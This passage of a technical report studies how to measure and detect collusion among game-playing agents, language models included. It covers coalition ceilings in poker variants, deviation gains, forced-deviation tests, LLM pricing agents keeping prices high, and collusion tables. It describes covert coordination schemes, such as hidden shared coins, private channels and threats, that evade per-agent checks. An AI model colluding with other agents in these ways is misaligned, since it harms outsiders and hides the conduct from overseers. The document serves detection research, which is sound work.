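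In an ordinary two-player game, an analyst avoids this explosion by storing one set of action probabilities for each information set. This doesn't work for a coordinated pair, because separate probabilities don't record whether the partners' choices are linked. A and B can each choose heads half the time whether they share a coin or flip separately. Carminati and colleagues describe the pair as a single player with a faulty memory, who knows A's card when acting for A but has forgotten it when acting for B. Finding the ceiling for such a player is NP-hard, so computer scientists do not expect any method to be fast on every large game. Celli and Gatti show that even finding the pair's best reply to one fixed outsider policy is hard.

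### Solving larger games

The usual way to handle the large number of joint plans is column generation, which relies on the fact that an optimal mixture often needs only a few of them.

1. Start with a short list of joint plans.
2. Solve the linear program using only those plans. This gives the pair's best mixture and the outsider's best policy against the list.
3. Search all joint plans for the one that earns the most against that outsider policy.
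4. If it earns more than the current mixture, add it to the list and return to step 2. Otherwise stop, because the mixture is optimal.

In the odd-one-out game, suppose the list contains only HH. The outsider chooses heads and the pair earns 0. The best reply to heads is TT, which earns 2, so the search adds it to the list. The pair now mixes HH and TT equally, and the outsider chooses at random. No joint plan earns more than 1 against this outsider, so the search ends without trying HT or TH.

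An analyst who has to stop early can still bound the ceiling. It is at least the value that the current mixture guarantees, and at most what the best joint plan earns against the current outsider policy.

The third step takes most of the time. Two papers speed it up by letting one partner randomise within each plan while the other plays deterministically: *Computing Ex Ante Coordinated Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, An and Černý, 2020) and *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2021). A single entry in the list can then replace many ordinary joint plans. For three-player Kuhn poker with twelve cards, Zhang and colleagues' program took ten seconds and 52 rounds, and its final mixture contained ten plans. For three-player Leduc hold'em with three ranks,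 it took about 80 minutes and 1,022 rounds, and the final mixture contained 63 plans.

Carminati and colleagues instead turn the team game into a two-player game that standard methods can solve. They imagine a coordinator who sees the betting but nobody's cards. Before a partner acts, the coordinator tells that partner what to do with each card it might hold, such as "bet with the Ace or the Jack, otherwise check". The partner follows the instruction for its actual card. If it checks, the coordinator knows that it has neither the Ace nor the Jack, and uses this in later instructions. The coordinator forgets nothing, so counterfactual regret minimisation works again. The partners need no real coordinator during play, because they can draw all its instructions in advance and each simulate it privately.

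The time and memory this conversion needs depend mainly on how much one partner knows that the other does not. On a three-player Leduc game with three ranks, Carminati and colleagues' program took about half a second to build the new game and 0.02 seconds to come within a thousandth of the solution, while column generation took 25 seconds. On twelve-card Kuhn poker, their program ran out of memory, while column generation finished in under a second. *Enhanced Equilibria-Solving via Private Information Pre-Branch Structure in Adversarial Team Games* (2024) reports a different conversion that was 183 to 694 times faster than an earlier one on small games, but that comparison does not include column generation.

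The maximum gain for a colluding pair is easiest to compute when the partners can exchange messages during play. Partners who tell each other everything are equivalent to one player with a perfect memory, and Celli and Gatti show that the time needed to compute the maximum grows only moderately with the size of the game.

### Ceilings in Kuhn poker

Farina and colleagues computed the most that two partners can win by agreeing on a plan in three-player Kuhn poker. With a three-card deck, that amount is zero regardless of where the partners sit. All three cards are dealt, so only the King can win a showdown. An outsider who puts in a second chip only with the King loses 1 with either of the other cards and wins at least 2 with the King, and so at worst breaks even on average. This is true even if the partners share their cards.

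With four cards, a colluding pair can gain a very small amount. The table compares Farina and colleagues' values with the range of payoffs in the family of equilibria described earlier. All values are in chips per hand.

| Partners | Equilibrium total | Ceiling with a plan | Gain over the highest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players 1 and 2 | −0.052 to −0.042 | −0.042 | 0 |
| Players 1 and 3 | 0.021 | 0.027 | 0.006 |
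| Players 2 and 3 | 0.021 to 0.031 | 0.038 | 0.007 |

Players 1 and 2 can gain nothing over the quiet equilibrium, to the four decimal places that Farina and colleagues give. The most any other pair can gain is less than the 1/96 of a chip by which Player 2 can shift the other players' payoffs without colluding. If the players rotate seats, the baseline is zero and the ceiling averages about 0.008 of a chip per hand. Although four-card Kuhn poker is useful for explaining collusion, it is poorly suited to detecting it from scores, because the luck of the cards is so large by comparison that perfect colluders would need about 40,000 hands before their expected gain was as large as one standard error.

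The partners gain far more from sharing cards than from sharing a plan. Suppose the outsider acts first and the partners can see each other's cards, so they know the outsider holds one of the two remaining cards. The outsider's best policy includes always checking, then calling a bet every time with the Ace, half the time with the King, and never with the Queen or Jack. The table shows how well the partners can do against this policy.

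| Partners' cards | Outsider's card | A best reply | Partners' payoffs, summed over both possible cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, Queen | King or Ace | Check, or bluff | −4 |
| Jack, King | Queen or Ace | Check | −1 |
| Queen, King | Jack or Ace | Check | −1 |
| Jack, Ace | Queen or King | Bet with the Ace | +2.5 |
| Queen, Ace | Jack or King | Bet with the Ace | +2.5 |
| King, Ace | Jack or Queen | Check, or bet with the Ace | +2 |

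The pair's payoffs across the twelve equally likely combinations sum to +1 chip, so the pair earns an average of 1/12 of a chip per hand, or about 0.083. The partners can guarantee this average against any outsider. They bet the Ace when their other card is the Jack or Queen. When they hold the Jack and Queen, they bluff half the time, and each partner is equally likely to make the bet. Otherwise they check. If the outsider opens with a bet, the partners always call with the Ace, and call one time in four when the King is their best card.

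This ceiling is 0.083, compared with 0.038 for a plan and at most 0.031 in the known equilibria. The pair's possible gain over those equilibria is therefore almost eight times as large when the partners see each other's cards as when they only agree on a plan. When the outsider acts last, the same kind of calculation gives a ceiling of exactly 0, up from −0.042. Adding a private message channel to this game raises what the pair can earn much more than letting the agents talk only before the deal.

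Coordination matters more with a larger deck. Zhang and colleagues compared it with independent play for decks of 8 to 12 cards, with the outsider acting last. With twelve cards, the pair loses 0.055 of a chip per hand if the partners randomise independently and 0.014 if they coordinate. Across the five decks, coordination removes between 59% and 77% of the loss. The values for independent play vary unevenly from one deck size to the next, which may mean that some are only approximate. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the finding that coordination reduces the loss.

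### Ceilings in Leduc hold'em

Colluders can gain much more in Leduc hold'em. Farina and colleagues give these upper limits on what a pair with a plan can gain, in chips per hand.

| Version | Outsider acts first | Outsider acts second | Outsider acts third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three ranks, one raise | 0.277 | 0.345 | 0.293 | 0.305 |
| Four ranks, one raise | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.085 | 0.123 |
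| Two ranks, two raises | 0.836 | 0.971 | 0.836 | 0.881 |

When agents rotate seats, the most a colluding pair can gain is the average of its maximum gains across seats. This average is about 40 times as high in the three-rank game as in four-card Kuhn poker.

The partners can get most of this with a simple agreement. Farina and colleagues also limited the number of plans the pair could mix between, though one partner could still randomise within each plan. With three plans, the pair in the three-rank game gets between 89% and 96% of the ceiling, depending on the seat. With a single plan, the partners don't coordinate their random choices, but they can still guarantee 0.145, 0.211 and 0.184 chips per hand in the three seats. Sharing randomness adds at most about 0.13 chips per hand, and much of the ceiling comes from two players trying to maximise their combined winnings.

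The figures depend on the exact rules. For a Leduc game with three ranks, one bet per round and the outsider playing last, Carminati and colleagues report a ceiling of 0.215, while Farina and colleagues report 0.293. The two game trees appear to have the same structure, so the difference may come from the stakes. An experimenter should compute the ceiling from the rules the agents will play by.

### The collusion index

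The ceiling and the baseline turn a gain in chips into a figure that is comparable across games:

collusion index = (the coalition's payoff − baseline payoff) ÷ (coalition ceiling − baseline payoff)

An index of 0 means that the coalition earned as much as it would have through honest play, 1 means that it reached the ceiling, and a negative index means that it did worse than honest play. This report introduces the normalisation to compare experiments. It is not a standard measure in the literature on team games, though it is analogous to the profit index that Calvano and colleagues use in studies of pricing algorithms.

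In the odd-one-out game the baseline is 0 and the ceiling is 1, so the index equals the pair's average total. Suppose the partners match in a share *m* of rounds and the outsider chooses at random. The pair's total averages +1 when they match and −1 when they differ, so its overall average is *m* − (1 − *m*) = 2*m* − 1. If they match in 65% of rounds, the index is 0.3. The pair's total in a single round has a standard deviation of about 1.25, so the standard error of the index over 100 independent rounds is about 0.125. An index of 0.3 would then be 2.4 standard errors above honest play.

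A pair can reach 0.3 by following a hidden coin in 30% of rounds and choosing independently at random in the rest. Two players with no agreement can also reach it if each happens to choose heads about 77% of the time, which two copies of the same language model might do because they share a bias. The two pairs score the same against an outsider who chooses at random. If the outsider instead responds as well as it can, the pair with the coin still earns 0.3, but the biased pair loses about 0.25, because the outsider also chooses heads and one of the partners is often left alone with tails.

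The ceiling assumes an outsider of this second kind, who knows the pair's policy but not the outcome of its hidden coin, and plays a best response. The numerator uses the pair's payoff against the outsider it actually played, so the index can exceed 1 if that outsider plays badly.

The score can also exceed 1 if the analyst chooses a ceiling for the wrong form of sharing. In four-card Kuhn poker with the outsider acting first, partners who see each other's cards would score almost 8 against the ceiling for partners who share only a plan. If the agents have a private channel during play, as in Zeng and Rudzicz's experiments, the analyst should use the ceiling for partners who can exchange messages.

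With a plan, the ceiling for Players 1 and 2 in that game equals their highest equilibrium payoff, so the distance is zero and the index is undefined. When the distance is very small, a little luck makes the index very large. It is safer to add up the gains over all seats, divide by the sum of the distances, and report the gain in chips beside the result.

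## Deviation gains and exploitability

A pair with a secret agreement and a pair that faces a weak outsider can have the same collusion index. To tell them apart, an analyst can calculate how much each player would gain by changing policy while the others keep theirs fixed.

### Three formulas

Write π for the policies of all *n* players, π₋ᵢ for everyone's policies except player *i*'s, and *U*ᵢ for player *i*'s expected payoff. The player's deviation gain is

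*d*ᵢ(π) = max *U*ᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − *U*ᵢ(π),

where the maximum runs over every policy πᵢ′ that the player could use. It can't be negative, because the player could always keep its present policy. Li and colleagues define exploitability as the average of these gains:

exploitability = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) ÷ *n*.

In a two-player zero-sum game, exploitability is the average amount by which the payoff each policy guarantees falls short of the most that player could guarantee. This interpretation doesn't hold with three players, because the formula has no term for two players changing their policies together. Exploitability is also an average, so it doesn't identify which players could gain. In a three-player game, an exploitability of 0.1 could mean that every player could gain 0.1, or that one could gain 0.3 and the other two nothing, so analysts should report each player's gain separately.

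For a coalition *S*, add up the members' payoffs and let them change policy together:

*D*(*S*) = max *U*ₛ(σ, π₋ₛ) − *U*ₛ(π),

where *U*ₛ is the coalition's total payoff, σ is any joint policy of its members, and π₋ₛ is the outsiders' policies. A shared coin adds nothing to this maximum, because a mixture of plans cannot earn more against a fixed outsider than the best plan in it. Shared cards or messages can raise it, since they make new plans possible.

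The joint deviation gain differs from the coalition ceiling because it assumes the outsider does not respond to the partners' deviation. If the outsider in the odd-one-out game always chooses heads, two partners who both choose tails earn 2 per round, twice their ceiling. A large joint deviation gain against a weak language model may therefore reflect the outsider's mistakes more than any advantage of working together.

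### Maximum harm with no deviation gain

Suppose the partners A and B follow their hidden coin in the odd-one-out game while the outsider C chooses at random. Each partner earns 0.5 per round and C loses 1. A partner has four ways to use the coin:

- follow it, and earn 0.5;
- do the opposite, and lose 0.5;
- ignore it and always choose heads, and earn 0; or
- ignore it and always choose tails, and earn 0.

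A colluder who does the opposite is therefore worse off by 1 per round. C can't gain by switching either, because it differs from the partners half the time whatever it chooses. All three deviation gains and exploitability are zero, even though the pair is earning the most it can and C is losing as much as any pair could force it to lose. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. No player gains by departing from their signal, even though the players' choices are not independent.

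An analyst who studies the agents one at a time would also miss the problem, because each agent chooses heads half the time, exactly as in the Nash equilibrium. If the analyst estimates the three policies separately and multiplies their probabilities, the exploitability and every agent's expected payoff come out to zero, and only C's actual losses show that this is wrong.

The table gives the deviation gains for five ways of playing, all with C choosing at random. The figures are per round.

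| How the partners play | C's payoff | Each partner's gain from deviating | C's gain from deviating | Exploitability | Pair's joint deviation gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, heads half the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden coin in 30% of rounds, otherwise independently | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Hidden coin in every round | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independently, heads 77% of the time | −0.3 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.7 |
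| Always heads | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |

The pair that follows a coin in 30% of rounds and the pair with a shared bias towards heads both have a collusion index of 0.3, but C's deviation gain differs between them. C could gain 0.55 per round against the biased pair by always choosing heads, so much of its loss there comes from its own failure to respond to the bias. No change of strategy would raise C's payoff against the pair that follows the coin.

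The joint deviation gain falls as collusion increases. It is largest when the partners play honestly and reaches zero when they are already winning as much as they can against this outsider. The gain at honest play therefore measures the incentive to collude. When computed from a suspected pair's actual play, it measures how much more they could still win together, so a low value is not evidence that they are honest.

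### A partner who gives up chips

Poker colluders can look different. Suppose three players are in the last round of betting with 6 chips in the pot. A bets 2, B holds a worthless hand, and C has an even chance of beating A. If B folds, C calls, which brings the pot to 10 chips. A and C each put in 2 and expect to win back 5 on average, for an expected profit of 3 each.

Now suppose B is A's partner and raises to 4. C takes the two bets as a sign of strength and folds. A raises again and B folds. A wins the 6 chips in the pot and B's 4, for a profit of 10, while B loses 4 and C makes nothing. The partners' total profit has risen from 3 to 6 at C's expense. B's deviation gain is 4 chips, because B would have lost nothing by folding at once.

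B has a reason to make this sacrifice only if A shares the winnings or returns the favour later. Without such an arrangement, raising with a worthless hand is a bad move, and language models make bad moves for many reasons. In the mismatched Kuhn poker policies described earlier, Player 2 could also gain 1/96 of a chip per hand by changing policy, although it wasn't trying to help anyone. A positive deviation gain means that a player is giving up money, but to infer collusion, the analyst also needs evidence that the sacrifice depends on who benefits.

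The sign of the individual deviation gain therefore depends on what holds the coalition together:

- If the partners share their winnings, a member may have a large positive gain from leaving, because the payoff in the game leaves out its share of the partner's profit.
- If they rely on correlated choices, nobody gains by leaving, and a member who leaves may lose.
- If they rely on threats, a member gains in the current round and loses later, so the answer depends on how many rounds the analyst counts.

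Individual deviation gains are still the right test for what Foxabbott and colleagues call strong collusion, which requires the collusive policies to form a Nash equilibrium. Partners who pool their winnings usually fail this test when the analyst counts each partner's payoff separately. If partners use a hidden coin to coordinate, they pass only if the analyst treats the coin as part of the game.

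### Computing a best response to a language model

In a small game, an experimenter can ask the model for a move many times at every information set, estimate the probability of each action, and compute a best response to the estimates. The calculation works backwards from the end of the game. At each of the deviating player's information sets, it weights every hidden state by the probability that the deal and the other players' moves lead there, averages each action's payoff over those states, and keeps the action with the highest average.

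Suppose a language model in the second seat plays the two-player Kuhn poker equilibrium from the beginning correctly, except that it never bluffs with the Jack. The first player still loses 1/18 of a chip per hand, so the error does not show in the scores. The first player's best response makes two changes. It folds the Queen to every bet, because the model bets only with the King, and it opens with a bet when holding the King, because checking no longer draws a bluff. Each change is worth 1/18 of a chip per hand, so the first player goes from losing 1/18 to winning 1/18, a deviation gain of 1/9. The model's own deviation gain is zero, because it earns as much by never bluffing as by bluffing one time in three, as long as the first player does not adapt.

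Sampling errors make these gains look larger than they are. If the model bluffs one time in three but the estimate is five percentage points too high, the calculated best response always calls with the Queen. If the estimate is five points too low, the best response always folds the Queen and opens with the King. In both cases, the first player appears to gain 1/60 of a chip by deviating, when the true gain is zero. A simple remedy is to use half of the samples to find the best response and the other half to calculate its payoff. This gives an unbiased estimate of what that policy would gain, although a better policy may exist.

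In three-player Kuhn poker, each player has 16 information sets, so drawing 100 samples at each takes only 1,600 replies per agent. Reproducing the conditions under which the agents played is harder. If two agents exchanged private messages, the experimenter has to include the messages in the prompts, or the samples will show how the agents play without them. If the agents' choices depend on a list they agreed on beforehand, the experimenter has to sample both agents with the same list and average the joint results over many lists. If each prompt includes a record of earlier hands, the number of possible contexts soon becomes too large to cover.

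In larger games, the experimenter can train an opponent against the model instead. *Profit is the Red Team* (2026) describes such a method for four kinds of repeated, turn-based economic interaction between two agents. The opponent's only training signal is its profit at the end of the episode, and no judge is needed to decide which tactics count as manipulation. The method excludes episodes with invalid interactions so that profit reflects strategy rather than broken output.

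The trained opponent's gain is a lower bound on the true deviation gain, because the best response earns at least as much. A large gain therefore proves that the model is exploitable, but failing to find one may only mean that the opponent was trained poorly. Prompting a strong model to play as well as it can, without training it for the game, may give a very loose bound. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model trained on the economic results of its bargaining extracted more than twice the surplus that far larger general-purpose models did, including GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. Using one of the larger models to approximate the best response would have missed more than half of the surplus that the trained model extracted.

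Experiments on negotiation suggest that positive deviation gains are common against language models. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* tests the models in auctions, markets and public goods games whose equilibria can be worked out by hand, and compares their results with the equilibrium and with their results against rational and adversarial opponents. The models conceded too much, gave way to strategic pressure, and anchored on opening figures. They often reached inefficient outcomes even in simple games.

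An agent that concedes too much to everyone would seem to favour its partner if the experimenter looked only at how it treats the partner. The experimenter should therefore measure the same agent's deviation gain in the control arm before treating a positive gain as a sign of collusion.

### Threats and repeated play

When the same agents meet many times, a player can deter its partner from undercutting it by threatening to stop cooperating. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 per period when both keep prices high and 6 when they compete. A seller that undercuts the other once earns 15 in that period, so its one-period deviation gain is 5.

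The undercutting may still be a mistake. Suppose the other seller responds with competitive prices for two periods, and a payoff is worth 0.9 as much one period later. The undercutter loses 4 in each of those periods, or 3.6 + 3.24 = 6.84 in present value, which is more than the 5 it gained. If the punishment lasted only one period, the loss would be 3.6, too little to deter the undercutting. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) builds on a general form of this condition from the economist Dilip Abreu. An arrangement is stable if, after any history, no player can gain more from a single deviation than it loses from the resulting punishment. The condition must also hold during the punishment, or nobody would carry it out.

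A threat that works is never used, so a record of smooth cooperation does not show whether one exists. The experimenter has to force a deviation and watch what follows. For language-model agents in a card game, this could work as follows:

1. Save a session, with every agent's full context, just before A would normally make a move that helps B.
2. Continue the session many times from that point without interfering.
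3. Continue it equally often with the same cards, but replace A's helpful move with another legal one.
4. Compare how B treats A in the later hands of the two sets.
5. Repeat the test with C making the replaced move, to see whether B reacts in the same way to an opponent.

The repetitions are necessary because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. The last step helps separate punishment from ordinary strategy, since B may have good reasons to play differently after any unexpected move. The test should also leave enough hands afterwards, because B cannot punish a deviation made in the final hand.

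Hidden information makes the test harder than in a market with public prices. If A folds, B usually can't tell whether A broke an agreement or just had a bad hand. The forced move should therefore be one that B can recognise as a breach, such as failing to raise when the agreement calls for a raise with any cards. This uncertainty also weakens the collusion, because partners who punish every suspicious fold will sometimes punish each other for having a bad hand.

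### Forced price cuts

The best-known forced-deviation experiment comes from research on pricing. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two firms that used Q-learning programs to set prices. A Q-learning program learns by trial and error to estimate the long-run payoff of each action in each situation. Each program chose from 15 prices and remembered only both firms' prices from the previous period. The programs were not instructed to collude and could communicate only through their prices. The firms' products were similar but not identical, so the cheaper firm sold more without taking the whole market.

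The programs played until neither one's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, and Calvano and colleagues repeated this in 1,000 sessions for each setting of the learning parameters. They measured the result with a profit index:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

Competitive profit is what each firm earns in the one-period Nash equilibrium, and monopoly profit is what it earns when the firms set prices to maximise their combined profit. An index of 0 means competition and 1 means perfect collusion. In the pricing model, the customers harmed by high prices respond only by buying less, whereas the upper end of the collusion index allows for an outsider who fights back.

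The profit index ranged from 70% to 90% across the learning parameters and averaged 85% in the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely. Two programs that had failed to learn could also have earned high profits, so Calvano and colleagues computed each program's best response to its rival's final strategy. In about half of the sessions, both programs were playing a best response along the path of prices they had settled on. The average loss from not playing a best response was only 0.2% of the payoff, so on average a program could gain almost nothing by deviating alone, even though prices were far above the competitive level.

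Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period, choosing the cut that would earn the most in that period, and let both programs follow their learned strategies afterward. The rival cut its price in response. Both prices then rose gradually, and in most cases they returned to their old level within five to seven periods. This punishment made the initial price cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and the program that made it lost 3–4% of its discounted profit on average.

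Small forced cuts provide some of the clearest evidence that this was punishment. After a small cut, both programs lowered their prices further in the next period, whereas a system that merely drifted back to its resting point would have started to raise them. From a common starting price of 1.78, the rival also dropped to about 1.54 whether the forced cut was large or small. Across the learning parameters, the correlation between harsher punishment and higher profits was 0.76.

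The controls support the same conclusion. Threats should have less effect on programs that hardly value future profits, and lowering the weight on the next period from 0.95 to 0.35 reduced the index to 16%. Up to 12 of those 16 points could arise because the list of available prices did not include the exact competitive price. Programs with no memory, which cannot punish anyone, also earned little more than the competitive profit. Calvano and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, in which short-sighted programs without memory kept prices even further above the competitive level than programs that could punish, which suggests a failure to optimise.

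Adding firms weakened the collusion but did not end it. The index fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. Unlike language models, all these programs needed a very long training period, typically hundreds of thousands of rounds or more.

### Language models that set prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put language models into almost the same market. Two copies of GPT-4 each set one price per period for 300 periods. Each saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written for itself. The models were prompted to seek the highest long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation, or that the competitor was a program.

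Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the prompt over 21 runs each. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other suggested trying risky or aggressive options and pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the prompt about profitability, and the firms' combined profit came close to that of a monopoly. They report that the findings also hold with GPT-5.2, with random noise in the market, and with two different kinds of pricing agent.

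To find out why, Fish and colleagues changed the agents' notes. Of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all of these were about avoiding one. The researchers reset the simulations to earlier periods, replaced an agent's plans with one of three such sentences, and erased its other notes. Over 3,024 trials, the agents set prices higher by about 5% of the monopoly mark-up. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. Some of each effect may come from erasing the notes, but erasing them can't by itself explain why the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions.

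This is good evidence that the written concern about price wars affects the price. Whether the other agent would in fact have started one is a separate matter, and here Fish and colleagues rely on a regression of each agent's price on both agents' previous prices:

| Effect on an agent's price of a previous price 1 unit higher | Prompt about profitability | Prompt about undercutting |
|---|---|---|
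| Its own previous price | 0.484 | 0.280 |
| Its competitor's previous price | 0.103 | 0.022 |

The positive coefficients mean that an agent tends to follow its competitor's price up or down and to stay there for a while. Fish and colleagues describe this as consistent with rewards and punishments. The pattern is stronger under the prompt that led to higher prices. Under the prompt about undercutting, the effect of the competitor's price is weakly distinguishable from zero.

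The estimated responses seem too small to deter undercutting on their own. Suppose one agent cuts its price by 1 unit for one period and both then follow the regression. The competitor's later price cuts add up to about 0.40 units under the prompt about profitability and 0.04 under the other prompt. Near the monopoly price, a small cut in a firm's own price raises its profit by about as much as an equal cut by its competitor lowers it. The competitor's cuts would therefore have to add up to at least 1 unit to make the deviation unprofitable. On these figures, an agent could gain by undercutting, and prices stay high partly because the agents try to avoid a price war that would be mild.

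This calculation assumes that the agents would react to a deliberate price cut as they did to ordinary price changes during the session. They might react much more strongly. Calvano and colleagues' programs, for example, responded to a small forced cut with a larger one. Since a simulation can be reset to any period, researchers could force a price cut and observe the agents' reaction.

Sivachandran and Paleja suggest a measure of punishment that doesn't depend on prices. It compares how likely an agent is to take each action after its partner has cooperated and after its partner has defected. The measure is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities. It is 0 if the agent ignores the defection and 1 if its responses never overlap. They prove that in a two-player game, any arrangement held together by punishment must produce a distance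 of at least (1 − *δ*) times the payoff lost through the punishment, divided by the range of possible payoffs in one period, where *δ* is the weight on the next period.

This minimum can be very small. With a weight of 0.9 and a punishment that lowers the payoff by a third of the payoff range, it is 0.033, or about three percentage points when there are two actions. An experimenter would need about 4,000 replies in each condition for a difference of that size to be three standard errors from zero. Sivachandran and Paleja tested their approach on Q-learning and on a version that uses a neural network instead of a table of estimates. A language model could change its behaviour in ways that depend on much more of the history than their proof allows for.

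### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) show in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that high prices can persist without threats even when no seller is failing to optimise. This contradicts the usual view in economics, which Calvano and colleagues follow, that collusion requires a scheme of rewards and punishments. In the 2024 model, one seller uses a no-regret learning algorithm, so in the long run no single fixed price would have earned it noticeably more. The other seller draws its price from the same fixed distribution in every period, regardless of what happens.

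A simple case shows how this keeps prices high. Suppose the cheaper seller takes the whole market, production costs nothing, and customers will pay up to 1. The seller with the fixed distribution draws a price between 0.37 and 1, with probability 0.37/*p* that the price is at least *p*. The learning seller earns about 0.37 on average at any price in this range, because its chance of making the sale is inversely proportional to its price. A slight adjustment to the distribution makes prices just below 1 the most profitable, so the learning seller settles there. The other seller makes the sale whenever it draws a lower price, which also earns it 0.37 on average. Customers pay an average of 0.74, although competition would have driven the price almost to zero.

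Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that some such pairs of algorithms form a Nash equilibrium when each seller chooses its algorithm once and for all. Neither seller could do better with a different algorithm, so their deviation gains are zero. A forced-deviation test would also find no punishment, because the seller with the fixed distribution does not react to a price cut and the learning seller hardly reacts to one unusual period after thousands of ordinary ones. Evidence of punishment supports a finding of collusion, but its absence cannot rule out equally large harm.

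The result depends on which algorithms are paired. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that prices in this simple market fall to the competitive level when both sellers use common no-regret algorithms that avoid prices with poor average results. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, found the same in simulations of the market that Calvano and colleagues used. They also prove that the no-regret property alone does not ensure competitive prices, because some pairs of no-regret algorithms reach arbitrarily high prices in a version of that market where customers must buy from one of the two firms.

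Nisan and Zerah identify a stricter property, domination avoidance, that does prevent collusion in this market. An algorithm with this property almost never uses an action if another would have earned more in nearly every past round. When such algorithms play one another, they eventually stop using dominated actions, which earn less than some alternative whatever the others do, and then actions that become dominated once those are gone. In this market, that leaves only prices close to the competitive one. Q-learning lacks the property because it may give up profit now to avoid a price war later, and Nisan and Zerah expect other sufficiently clever agents to lack it too.

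Their theorem covers any finite game, but how much it rules out depends on the game. In the odd-one-out game, heads is better in some situations and tails in others, so the theorem excludes neither. Partners who follow a hidden coin also have no regret, because always choosing heads or always choosing tails would have earned each of them 0.5 less per round. The outsider would not have lost any less by doing either.

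## Collusion tables: how each player's actions change the others' payoffs

Calculating a deviation gain requires the players' policies, but an investigator often has only a record of the hands they played. In 2013, Mazrooei and colleagues devised a method for working from such a record. It estimates how much each action raised or lowered every player's expected payoff, then totals the effect of each player's actions on each player's payoff. The resulting collusion table shows who helped or hurt whom, and the investigator doesn't have to guess beforehand how a pair might be colluding.

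### Building the table

The method needs a value function, which estimates what each player will win from any point in the game. *V*ⱼ(*h*) is the estimate of player *j*'s winnings after the history *h*, the full sequence of deals and actions so far, including cards that some players cannot see. When the hand ends, the estimate must equal the player's actual payoff.

For every action, the analyst subtracts each player's estimate just before the action from the estimate just after it. The table entry for the effect of player *k* on player *j* is the sum of these changes over all of *k*'s actions:

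*C*(*j*, *k*) = Σ [*V*ⱼ(*ha*) − *V*ⱼ(*h*)],

where *h* runs over the points at which *k* acts and *a* is the action *k* takes there. Changes caused by the deal of the cards go into a separate column for chance. The analyst then averages the tables of all the hands that the same players played together.

Mazrooei and colleagues give this example for a single hand. Each entry is the change in the row player's payoff caused by the column player's actions.

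| Effect on | A's actions | B's actions | C's actions | Chance | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 | −9 |
| B | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 | −21 |
| C | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 | +30 |

The published table lists C's effect on A as +2, but only +1 is consistent with its totals and scores. Each column sums to zero because the game is zero-sum, so anything one player gains from an action, the others lose. Each row sums to that player's payoff, assuming the players start with equal prospects.

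C won 30 in this hand and the other two lost, so the payoffs give no reason to suspect A and B. The chance column shows that C's luck with the cards was worth 45. A's actions helped B, B's actions helped A, and both hurt C.

Mazrooei and colleagues compute two scores for each pair from the table. The total impact score is the sum of the four entries for the two players' effects on themselves and each other. For A and B, this is −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = 12. In a three-player game, it equals the third player's loss from the pair's actions, which is 5 + 7 here.

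The marginal impact score for a pair of players adds up how much more each one raises the other's payoff than the average payoff of the remaining players. A's actions raised B's payoff by 8 and lowered C's by 5, a difference of 13. B's actions raised A's payoff by 13 and lowered C's by 7, a difference of 20. The score for A and B is therefore 33. The other two pairs have negative scores: −10 and −14 for A and C, and −14 and −19 for B and C.

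### Who gets the credit depends on the value function

Mazrooei and colleagues derive their value functions from a reference strategy. Each function estimates what a player would win on average if everyone followed that strategy for the rest of the hand. If a player follows it, their column averages zero over many hands, because the estimate before each action already averages over the actions the player might take. A column therefore measures the effects of departing from the reference strategy.

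In the poker hand described earlier, B raises with a worthless hand to drive C out of a pot that A then wins. This example shows how much the choice of reference strategy matters. The table gives the changes in the three players' estimates under two reference strategies, averaged over the cases where C's hand is better than A's and those where it is worse.

| Action | Sensible play expected (A, B, C) | Calls expected from everyone (A, B, C) |
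|---|---|---|
| B raises | +7, −4, −3 | +1, −2, +1 |
| C folds | 0, 0, 0 | +5, 0, −5 |
| A raises again | 0, 0, 0 | +2, −2, 0 |
| B folds | 0, 0, 0 | −2, +2, 0 |

Under the sensible strategy, C folds to the raise and A calls it, so the whole change is attributed to B's raise, and A and B have a total impact of 3. If the reference strategy always calls instead, the raise appears to help C as much as A, and C's fold appears to give A 5 chips. The total impact is then −1 for A and B and +2 for A and C, which makes C, the victim, look like A's partner.

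The same problem occurred in practice. In *Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, the thesis behind the 2013 paper, Mazrooei (2012) tested an always-call reference on two matches of a million hands, each with two colluders and one outsider. In both matches, the most suspicious pair by both scores was one of the colluders and the outsider. Mazrooei also calculated tables for three identical honest agents. The entries ranged in size from 89 to 572 thousandths of a big blind per hand with the always-call reference, but none was larger than 1.6 with a reference computed by CFR, the self-play method that had also produced the agents.

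### Training agents to collude

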